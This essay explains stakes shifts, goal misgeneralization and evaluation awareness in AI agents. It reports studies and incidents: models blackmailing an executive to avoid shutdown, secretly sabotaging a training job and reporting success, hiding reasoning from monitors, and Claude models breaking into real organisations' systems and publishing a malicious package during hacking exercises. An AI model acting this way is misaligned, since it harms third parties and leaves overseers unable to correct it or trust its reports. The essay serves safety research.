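Plaut and coauthors studied a related question, whether a language model's confidence reveals its mistakes. They tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability a model gave its top answer helped predict whether that answer was correct, and it was a better predictor in more capable models. In chat models, though, the probabilities did not match how often the answers were correct. Confidence may therefore help catch wrong answers, but a stakes shift need not involve a wrong answer, since FLUSHDB is the right command for emptying either database.

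### Can a detector catch the moved coin?

CoinRun should be a good test for novelty detectors, because a coin in the middle of a level never appeared in training. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could notice the change and ask for help in time. They trained a novice on normal levels and an expert on levels with moved coins. The novice then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, using a rule at every time step to choose between its own action and the expert's. The researchers compared the reward earned under each rule at each rate of asking, because help is harder to provide in some applications than in others.

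Five of the rules relied on the novice's uncertainty about its next action. One, for example, triggered a request for help when the novice's most likely action had an unusually low probability. All five did better than no help, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the novice mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin and found nothing at the end, and rarely when it came across the coin.

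Two more rules applied Deep SVDD, the one-class method described earlier, one to the game images and the other to the novice's internal features. The rule based on features beat the uncertainty rules, while the one based on images only barely beat them. Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat all five uncertainty rules and roughly matched Deep SVDD. The researchers suspect that random requests do well because many of them come early, while the expert can still steer the agent to the coin. The better Deep SVDD rule also asked throughout the level, and they found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

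The 2024 paper did not test ensembles. That result comes from a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which was still under submission when Plaut summarized it. In the newer experiment, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the novice has asked. The random baseline decides at the start of each level, with probability p, whether to ask, so its average return is

return(p) = (1 − p) · G_novice + p · G_expert,

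where G_novice and G_expert are the average returns of the two agents playing alone. This is a straight line between the two, and a useful rule has to lie above it. According to Plaut, neither the ensemble nor Deep SVDD did. The plotted returns all lie between roughly 8 and 10 out of a possible 10. The novice was therefore still getting the coin in most levels, and better timing could only add so much.

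Two simple rules did best. One was the old uncertainty rule based on the novice's highest action probability. The other gave the novice a small fixed chance of asking for help at every step, much like the random baseline of 2024, so "no better than random" means something different in the two experiments. The second rule works because it acts as a timer. With a 0.5 percent chance per step, for instance, the novice will have asked for help within 50 steps in 22 percent of cases and within 1,000 steps in more than 99 percent. The expert therefore tends to take over in levels where the novice has been stuck for a long time, even though the rule doesn't use the image. Plaut notes that the rule succeeds only because pursuing the wrong goal does no harm in CoinRun, and suggests testing a version in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal.

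### Learning when to defer to an expert

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the problem to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The novice can hand over control and take it back, but it never interacts with the expert during training. A rule's score is the reward it earns minus a penalty for each step of expert help, combined over a range of penalty sizes. To choose thresholds without the expert, the researchers used an undertrained version of the novice to stand in for the novice, and the fully trained novice to stand in for the expert.

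The researchers compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random outperformed more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the novice's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Performance rose substantially in 10 environments when the researchers trained rules directly on the test tasks with the expert present, so there is still a lot of room for improvement. They conclude that existing methods consider too narrow a range of rules. Their version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels instead of the coin's position, so it tests whether a novice can recognize when a level is too hard for it, not whether it has learned the wrong goal.

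There are also some theoretical guarantees. Plaut and coauthors proved that an agent can approach a mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The agent asks when its situation is too unlike those it has met before. The proof assumes that the agent can measure this likeness perfectly and that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. Liaw and Plaut proved a related result for an agent without a mentor that can decline to act. They assume that rewards do not change abruptly:

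|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′),

where r(s) is the average reward for acting in situation s, d is the distance between two situations and L is a constant.

A stakes shift breaks this condition. Two sessions can have identical text even though one runs on a practice database and the other on a live one. The same command can then be harmless in the first session and ruinous in the second. But the agent can compute d only from what it reads, so the distance between the sessions is zero, and the condition requires their rewards to be equal whatever the value of L.

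### Why the detectors miss the coin

The coin's new position is visible in the images, and Trinh and colleagues showed that a rule can learn to use it. They trained two rules on the test levels themselves, which would rarely be possible in practice. The rule that used the images triggered requests for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used the novice's internal features triggered them 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, because it had learned to trigger them near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both rules earned far more reward than any of the standard methods, so a high reward doesn't prove that a rule detects the coin's new position.

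The novice's features apparently don't represent the coin. Training strengthens whatever helps earn reward, and since the coin was always beside the wall, the network didn't need to represent it. A detector that reads only those features can't recover information they don't contain. The classifier of cats, trucks and airplanes described earlier failed on dogs for much the same reason.

The coin is in the images but takes up very few pixels, while backgrounds, ground colors and monsters differ from level to level. A novelty score adds up deviations across all these features. Suppose an image has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 in training, and the score is the squared distance from the average image. Familiar images score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. Moving the coin shifts one feature by three standard deviations, which adds only 9 to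 the average score. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the detector catches about 5 percent of the images with a moved coin. A rule that checks only the coin's feature catches about 66 percent at the same false alarm rate, but using it requires knowing which feature to check.

These scores weight a feature by how it varied in training, without regard to the agent's goal. The coin's position relative to the wall never varied in training, so a Mahalanobis distance that included this position as a feature would, in principle, be extremely large when the coin is moved. But it would be just as large after a change in anything else that had stayed constant, such as the color of the wall, and most such changes are harmless.

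Ensembles probably also fail because their members can all learn the same wrong goal. Shah and colleagues had suggested keeping many models that all fit the training data and deferring to people when the models disagree. But Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goal in training runs that started from different random seeds. If every model in the ensemble runs to the right, there is no disagreement to trigger a deferral to people.

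Armstrong and colleagues got around this by deliberately looking for rival goals. Their proprietary method, ACE, used images from 50 of the changed levels, without any reward information, to produce two candidate goals that corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, without any human choice, got it in 65.42 percent. The method needs images that distinguish the two goals, and two identical database sessions would not provide an equivalent.

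Another approach is to inspect the agent instead of its inputs. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose decision rules form a tree that people can read. Its case study uses a grid game in which the goal was always in the top right corner during training. It shows how a readable tree can help reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal.

### From moved coins to changed stakes

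In the earlier notation, moving the coin changes P(x), because images with a coin in the middle of a level become common. It doesn't change P(z | x), because the game is equally harmless in training and testing. A pure stakes shift changes P(z | x) but not P(x), so CoinRun can't show that detectors miss hidden stakes. We know that they do from the total variation bound.

CoinRun does show that standard detectors can miss a change even when the evidence is plain. A coin in the wrong place is easy to distinguish from one at the wall, so the bound allowed for a detector that performed much better. A detector that reads an agent's session is likely to have the same weakness, as the earlier dilution example with a server's name suggested.

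Requests for help can also come too late in high-stakes situations. A novice that asks for help at the wall can still turn back for the coin, but an agent that has emptied the customer database can't restore the data unless someone kept a backup.

The explanation based on missing features is less likely to carry over to language models. CoinRun agents learned everything from a single reward, which they could earn without representing the coin. A language model has trained on a lot of text about production servers before it is trained as an agent, so it very probably represents the difference between "prod" and "staging". If it deletes live records despite a clear label, it is more like the agent that kept following a bad partner, which also had the relevant information in its input and did not act on it.

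The remedy that worked in CoinRun, placing 2 percent of the coins at random, also depended on a visible difference, since the agent could see where each coin was. Suppose developers instead penalized an agent for emptying 2 percent of its practice databases, with nothing in the input to show which ones. The agent could not learn to spare only those databases, because they would look the same as the rest. It could only learn to delete less often overall, or to first run a check that reveals the difference, if one is available.

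## Can a model tell whether its actions are real, and does it behave accordingly?

Unlike CoinRun agents, language models have trained on descriptions of staged scenarios and AI safety evaluations, so a model can recognize that its situation resembles one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it covers anything from a vague suspicion to a firm statement that the session is a test. In the earlier notation, the model is estimating z from x, which helps only if the estimate is roughly right and the model acts on it.

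### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test of an AI model or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, while a simple human baseline reached 0.92. Both people and models did better on agents' sessions than on chats.

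The total variation bound implies that an AUROC of 0.83 requires a distance of at least 0.42 between the two sets of transcripts, and an AUROC of 0.92 requires at least 0.60. So the tests of 2025 differed a great deal from real use, but some of that difference probably had little to do with stakes. For example, a reader can tell a multiple-choice question in a public benchmark from a request for help with a cover letter without considering whether anyone could get hurt.

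Asking a model whether it is being evaluated can give a different result from waiting for it to raise the subject. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Opus 4.6 recognized an evaluation in 80 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11 percent. Counting only the disclosures would have wrongly suggested that awareness was falling.

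Other recent models often raise the question. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts or answers.

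Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method, which appears in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator uses interpretability tools, which translate the model's internal activity into something readable, to review each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readouts show no sign of evaluation awareness, 2 to 5 means the signs are weak or unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or more means the readouts link the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 percent of its transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

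These percentages measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. The 80 percent for Opus 4.6 is the share of correct identifications, the 96 percent for Mythos 5.2 is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility, and the 43 percent is the share of transcripts in which a judge thought awareness had shaped a decision. A model could consider the possibility in every run and still score low on Anthropic's scale. The four scores from Anthropic's pipeline are easier to compare with each other, and they suggest that awareness affects more decisions in the newest model.

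Counts based on written reasoning are also becoming less dependable. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI instructs them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. AISI explicitly told the models what to leave out, so its result doesn't establish that they hide suspicions unprompted. But a transcript that never mentions a test is now weaker evidence that the model did not recognize one.

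### What recognition implies for detection

If models can recognize tests, the input must contain clues that it is a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers that inconsistent tool responses or data can reveal a test. Anthropic noticed another clue in its own simulated hacking exercises, where messages supposedly from people were written by a language model and could sound like it. A detector trained on labeled examples could use such clues to estimate z, even where a novelty score would miss them.

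However, these are signs of an artificial environment, and they disappear when the practice system is a faithful copy. A test database filled with last night's customer records contains no invented names or implausible dates, so evaluation awareness would not help there.

A high rate of suspicion on tests is also hard to interpret without the rate on real sessions. Suppose a model raises the possibility of a test in 96 percent of tests and 5 percent of real sessions. Its suspicion is about 19 times as likely in a test, so it is strong evidence that a session is a test. If a second model has the same rate on tests but raises the possibility in 90 percent of real sessions, the ratio is only 1.07 and its suspicion is almost worthless as evidence. Both models would score 96 percent on an evaluation that contained only tests. Needham and colleagues avoided this problem by including transcripts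 from real use.

Mundane scenarios can also make agents suspect a test. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) asked agents to do an ordinary office job, assigning four employees to two tasks through a simulated company chat. The agents often wrote that they might be in an evaluation. They were right, but the same habit in a real office would produce false alarms, and a model that treats real requests as staged could cause harm.

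A test can have real consequences. In the hacking exercises that Anthropic investigated, Claude recognized that it was in an evaluation, but its actions still reached other organizations' systems through an open internet connection. A model that knows it is being tested can therefore still be wrong to think that nothing is at stake. Scores for evaluation awareness count recognizing the test as a success, but a safe decision depends on judging correctly whether anything is at stake.

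### Why a model might assume that nothing is real

Developers train agents largely in simulations because an agent learning by trial and error makes many mistakes, and they don't want those mistakes to happen on live systems. A model could learn from this that situations like its own are nearly always simulated. If it later acted on a real system, it would need a lot of evidence to conclude that the system was real.

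Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 training sessions of a certain kind were simulations, so that the prior odds are 999 to 1 against reality. The agent then finds a genuine security certificate, which appears in every real session but only one simulation in 50. This evidence favors reality by 50 to 1, and the new odds are

P(real | x) / P(simulated | x) = (1 / 999) × 50 = 50 / 999.

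The probability that the situation is real is 50 / 1,049, or about 4.8 percent. An agent that concludes "this is probably a simulation" has calculated correctly, but whether 4.8 percent is low enough to carry on depends on how much harm the action could do.

If the agent is making a mistake, it is in the prior odds. The agent is no longer in training, and the share of sessions that are real may be different in deployment. If nine out of ten sessions with a company's customers involve live systems, the prior odds are 9 to 1 that a session is real, and the same certificate raises the probability to 99.8 percent. The agent sees the same input x in both cases. To choose the right prior, it would have to know which population of sessions it is in, which is often what it is trying to find out.

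More evidence can correct a bad prior if the pieces are independent. Suppose the original odds are 999 to 1 against the situation being real, and each sign is 50 times as likely to appear in a real situation as in a simulation. Two independent signs then raise the probability that the situation is real to 71 percent, and three raise it to 99.2 percent. But a simulation good enough to reproduce a genuine certificate may also reproduce real websites and real delays. In the extreme case where any simulation with the first sign has all the others, the probability stays at 4.8 percent however many signs the agent collects. A model that considers a perfect replica possible can therefore explain away almost any evidence that its situation is real.

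Realistic tests show more accurately how a model behaves when it can't spot a test, but they also remove some of the evidence that would let it recognize a live system. If developers make simulations realistic enough that half of them include a genuine-looking certificate, the certificate favors reality by only 2 to 1, and the agent's estimate that the system is real drops to 0.2 percent.

Language models do not run this calculation explicitly, and the odds here are invented. But a skewed training history could have much the same effect, and Anthropic has proposed this as a partial explanation of what its models did.

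### "It's only a simulation" as an excuse in training

Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it on the grounds that the environment was fake. About one in 4,000 of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos 5 fit that description. They were concentrated in a group of tasks in which the model operates a website or desktop application through its graphical interface.

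Some of those tasks were faulty, and the intended solution was unavailable. The model then tried to finish by making up data, guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting the passwords of other accounts, or bypassing logins and warnings. In one episode it needed to buy a ticket and had no credit card, but it could see a colleague's. It noted that using the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely.

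In all these episodes the websites and applications were mock-ups, so the model was right about its environment. Anthropic hypothesizes that training on so many simulations may have biased its models toward concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. The company sees a separate problem in a model treating aggressive acts as acceptable in a simulation at all, since the model may not be able to tell a simulation from reality.

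The records give the hypothesis only limited support. If training had simply rewarded the excuse, it should have become more common, but within the affected groups of tasks its frequency in Mythos 5 fell from 0.65 percent early in training to 0.14 percent late in training. The frequency of the excuse also doesn't predict later behavior very well. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise, modeled on its incidents, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It then measured how often each model committed at least one severely harmful act in a run, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software. The table compares those rates with the frequency of the excuse late in training.

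| Model | "Only simulated" excuse, late in training | Runs with a severely harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.089% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.074% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.14% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 0.21% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.022% | 33% |

Opus 5 used the excuse nearly ten times as often as Mythos 5.1, yet the two did about equally badly in the exercise. Mythos 5 used it less often than Opus 5 and did far worse. The models are hard to compare because they were trained on different mixes of tasks. An excuse that a model writes down once in a thousand episodes may also be a poor measure of an expectation that affects every episode.

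One experiment suggests that training on appropriate boundaries also matters. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of exercises on such boundaries. In some exercises, the task was impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. Anthropic then scored both this version and the released model for biased reasoning, which includes explaining away evidence that a target is real. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the version with the extra exercises averaged 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Since the extra exercises were training environments, a model evidently can learn restraint without practicing on live systems. We can't tell from the comparison whether it also became better at recognizing live systems.

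### Sorting runs by what the model said

The simplest way to study whether a model's beliefs about its situation affect its conduct is to have it state those beliefs and then compare the runs. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. In one version, they instructed the model to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

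Anthropic's hacking exercise had the opposite result. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act in 82 percent of its runs, and in 76 percent of those harmful runs it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it wrote that the infrastructure was real but the people it encountered were bots or actors. It never described both as real in a harmful run. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only when they stated the environment was a simulation.

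The blackmail figures give the rate of harm for each stated belief, while the Mythos 5 percentages give the stated belief among harmful runs. If Mythos 5 had called the environment fake in every run, including the harmless ones, all the harmful runs would have contained that statement even if the belief had no effect on its behavior. According to Anthropic, the newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and they were also less likely to do serious harm when they did conclude this. So a change in what the models believed can't fully explain the improvement.

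In a third setting, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found that a model secretly sabotaged work about as often when it mentioned that the scenario might be an evaluation as when it did not. They placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run a training job that the model, acting as a research agent, had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing a data file with zeros and then reporting that the job had succeeded. It mentioned a possible evaluation in 12 runs, and it sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8.

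With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two rates are about 32 to 81 percent and 22 to 78 percent, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected a test most often and was the only one of the twelve models to sabotage the job covertly more than once. Lynch and colleagues note that both tendencies might come from recognizing the scenario as a test, but the models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate that cause.

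All these comparisons are correlations, and they could mislead because a model might settle on an action first and then write whatever makes it look reasonable. It might write "This is a simulation" because it had already decided to attack. A model that was never going to blackmail anyone might likewise remark that the scenario looks like a test of its ethics.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, give some evidence that decisions can come this early. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, move through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, which showed when its preference settled. In the median decision, this happened about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also contained an explicit commitment to a move, the preference nearly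 always settled before it, by a median of 523 tokens. Choosing a direction in a maze is much simpler than judging whether a company is real, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model reached its decision in the order its written argument follows.

A model may also say something different when asked than it says unprompted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied simulated copies of an AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people with malicious software. The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. So although the model in Anthropic's exercise never openly stated in a harmful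 run that it believed the situation was real, it might still have acknowledged the danger if asked.

### Changing the belief

Experiments that change what a model believes about its situation can provide better evidence of what causes its behavior. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. It measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Training against this behavior reduced its rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment, so some of the improvement could have occurred because they suspected they were being tested.

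The researchers therefore edited passages about being tested in the model's reasoning and let it continue from the edited text. The model took covert actions less often when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more often when it did not. Because the researchers chose which version the model received, this is causal evidence, and it points in the same direction as the blackmail result.

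It is unclear how closely such edits imitate a belief. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the transplanted text. Written reasoning can thus strongly influence a model even if the model would never have produced it. An edited sentence such as "this is real" may affect the next action more than a conclusion the model reached gradually from evidence. In one of Anthropic's hacking sessions, for instance, added signs of a real internet changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did.

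Steering avoids the text and changes the model's internal activity. A common method is to record the activations for prompts that look like tests and for prompts that look like real use, and to subtract one average from the other:

v = mean f(x | test) − mean f(x | real use),

where f(x) is the list of internal features from the earlier section on detectors. Subtracting a multiple of v while the model works should make it process its situation as less like a test.

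Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model with a known difference in behavior. They first trained it on documents describing a model that adds type hints, an optional kind of annotation in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. The documents also described a cue that always indicated a test. After further training, the model wrote more type hints in test settings. Steering suppressed the difference even when the cue was present, and it worked with a vector from the original model, before any of this training. A developer who suspects a model of behaving differently during tests would therefore not need to have observed the difference before using this method.

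Type hints are harmless, so that experiment shows only that steering can stop a model's behavior from depending on test cues. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it used steering to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested, and misaligned behavior became more common in some scenarios. This suggests that recognizing the tests had been improving the model's results.

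A vector that separates tests from real use may also capture differences in tone, topic or formality, so subtracting it to steer the model would change those too. Steering may also fail to control the decision, because a detector can find information in a model that the model isn't using. Okcu and colleagues could read some facts about the grid almost perfectly from the model's activations, but their targeted edits to those activations affected its moves much less than changes to the reasoning text did.

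They tried to measure that disconnection with what they call the belief-action gap. For an agent that takes action a, it is

R = max_a′ Σ_s q(s) · g(T(s, a′)) − Σ_s q(s) · g(T(s, a)),

where q(s) is the estimated probability the model assigns to situation s, T(s, a) is the situation that follows from action a, and g is the value the model appears to place on it. The gap is zero if the model takes the best action according to its own beliefs and preferences. It was 0.467 on average before the model had reasoned and 0.268 afterward. In a few cases the model correctly reported a wall in its path and walked into it anyway.

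The exact size of the gap deserves little weight. The researchers inferred the model's preferences from its moves, and their estimates correctly predicted new moves only 29 percent of the time before reasoning and 45 percent afterward, compared with 25 percent for a random guess among four directions. Some moves that seem to go against the model's preferences may just reflect errors in those estimates. The result with the walls is harder to explain this way, and it resembles the case of the Valkey agents that emptied a production database after being told which database was the production one.

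### Why the effect runs both ways

Whether a model behaves better or worse when it thinks it is being tested probably depends on what it thinks the test involves. "This is a test" can mean that somebody is grading the model, which gives it a reason to behave well, but it can also mean that nobody will get hurt, which removes one. In the blackmail scenario, where an AI must choose between its own survival and an executive's privacy, the test is probably meant to examine the model's ethics. In a hacking exercise, the stated purpose is to break into machines, so a model that thinks everything is simulated may regard an attack as part of the exercise.

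This explanation fits the results, but no experiment described here has separated the two meanings. A direct test would independently vary whether the model is told that an evaluator will grade its conduct and whether it is told that the systems are real, covering all four combinations. The hacking incidents correspond to an evaluation on real systems, a combination that ordinary tests rarely include.

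An evaluator has to correct for the two directions in opposite ways. Suppose the model's belief that it was in a test caused the whole difference in the 2025 blackmail experiment, that the model said it was in a test in nine out of ten evaluation runs, and that it took every real session for real. The evaluation would then record blackmail in about 11 percent of runs, while the rate in comparable real sessions would be 55 percent. Apollo Research (2026) describes this direction when it warns that a deceptive model may appear harmless in an evaluation and behave differently once deployed.

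Tests may make a model look worse than it is if it does harm only when it thinks its surroundings are fake, but this depends on the model recognizing real systems when it reaches them. If it starts from odds of 999 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated, it could encounter strong evidence of a live system, still conclude that the system is probably simulated, and behave there just as it did in the test. The rate of harm in the simulation would then be a fair guide to its conduct in reality.

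Published assessments often leave unclear how awareness of being evaluated changes a model's behavior. cheema notes that the Mythos 5.2 system card reports how often this awareness appeared to shape a decision but gives little indication of whether the decision became better or worse, or by how much. Such awareness also makes apparent progress hard to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

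Developers would like a model to behave the same way whether or not its actions are real, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful acts in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model states in its reasoning that nothing is real.

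## What happened when Claude models in hacking exercises reached real systems?

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its models had broken into real organizations' systems while working on hacking exercises. The models had received the same sort of prompt as in any other exercise, and Anthropic believed the networks were cut off from the internet. These incidents are the closest thing to a natural experiment on a shift in stakes, because the tasks were familiar and the main difference was that the models' actions could reach real systems.

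In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), explains that most of Anthropic's hacking tests have no internet connection and that the company tells the model so. It told the models the same thing in the exercises that went wrong, which an outside firm called Irregular had built. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open. Anthropic also hadn't specified in its prompts which systems the models could attack.

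This has weaknesses as an experiment, since four different models worked on different exercises. Anthropic also found the incidents by searching for break-ins, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model with an open connection leaves other people's systems alone. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, and found six harmful ones. It found a seventh, from January, only in August, in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

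### What each model did

In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable, recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to end the session. The command didn't work, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found a way onto the internet and broke into a third party's machine. It changed the machine's settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The session ended when the model used up its allowance of text.

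Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions trying to break into a fictional company's chat application, without success. It then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name, which it attacked in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and collected chat histories, until the company's system stopped responding.

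Claude Mythos 5 decided to win its exercise by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. One system leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session ran out of time while the model was preparing another.

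An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, was working on its assigned target machine when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours, as configured. The model went looking for the target and reached the internet. It wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether what it had found was real, and decided that it was inside a sealed replica. It assumed neighboring machines were other contestants' targets, broke into one organization's systems, downloaded files and left behind a way to control a machine remotely. Several hundred actions later, it noticed the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

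### The same evidence in and out of context

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's defenses against automated sign-ups suggested it was on the real internet, and that publishing the package there would then be a real attack, which was not acceptable. One action later, it was fairly confident that everything was simulated. Its reasons were poor. It didn't recognize the authorities behind the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and it thought a system date in 2026 proved the environment was staged, even though a model in real use should expect dates later than those in its training data.

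Anthropic tested whether the model could recognize such evidence by showing each tool output from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or for about 1 percent of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation 72 percent of the time and otherwise didn't address whether they were real.

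Some of that gap is reasonable, because the copies hadn't read the false statement about internet access and hadn't started, as Mythos 5 had, on a network that really was simulated. The 79 percent would also mean more if we knew how many outputs from genuine simulations the copies would have called real.

But a model's skepticism should decrease as evidence accumulates, unless the model thinks it may be in a replica realistic enough to produce all of that evidence. In that case it has a reason to run tests, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically in nearly 1,900 actions.

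The research model ran tests but still wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Some of its evidence was misleading, because a well-known public file store seemed to be missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. A separate copy that judged the observations one at a time labeled 66 percent of them as signs of the real internet. In its reasoning, the original model had labeled 31 percent that way, 38 percent as signs of a simulation and 24 percent as ambiguous. When Anthropic replayed this deliberation, the model decided it was in a simulation 75 percent of the time, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

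Anthropic also paused the recording of Mythos 5's run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online, around action 1,400. Over the same period, there were more and more signs in the session that the internet was real.

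Twice during the run, the system replaced earlier text in the session with a summary so that the model could keep working. After one replacement, the share of answers that acknowledged real effects jumped from near zero to about 40 percent, then settled at around 30 percent. The network had not changed, so the model's stated belief probably depended partly on what the summary included.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that no operator would read. It did so in 27 percent of those answers, compared with 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to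 1 or 2 percent when asked why it was going ahead, though it had learned nothing new.

### Editing the evidence

In a resampling experiment, researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a recorded session, often after editing the text, and see what it does next. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from two points, one while it was still exploring and one just before it committed to publishing the package. The researchers added signs that the environment was real to some replays, such as the details of a genuine security certificate, and signs that it was simulated to others.

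At the later point, the realism cues raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. At the earlier point, it acted outside the exercise in between about 74 and 89 percent of replays, depending on the condition, and neither kind of cue had a clear effect.

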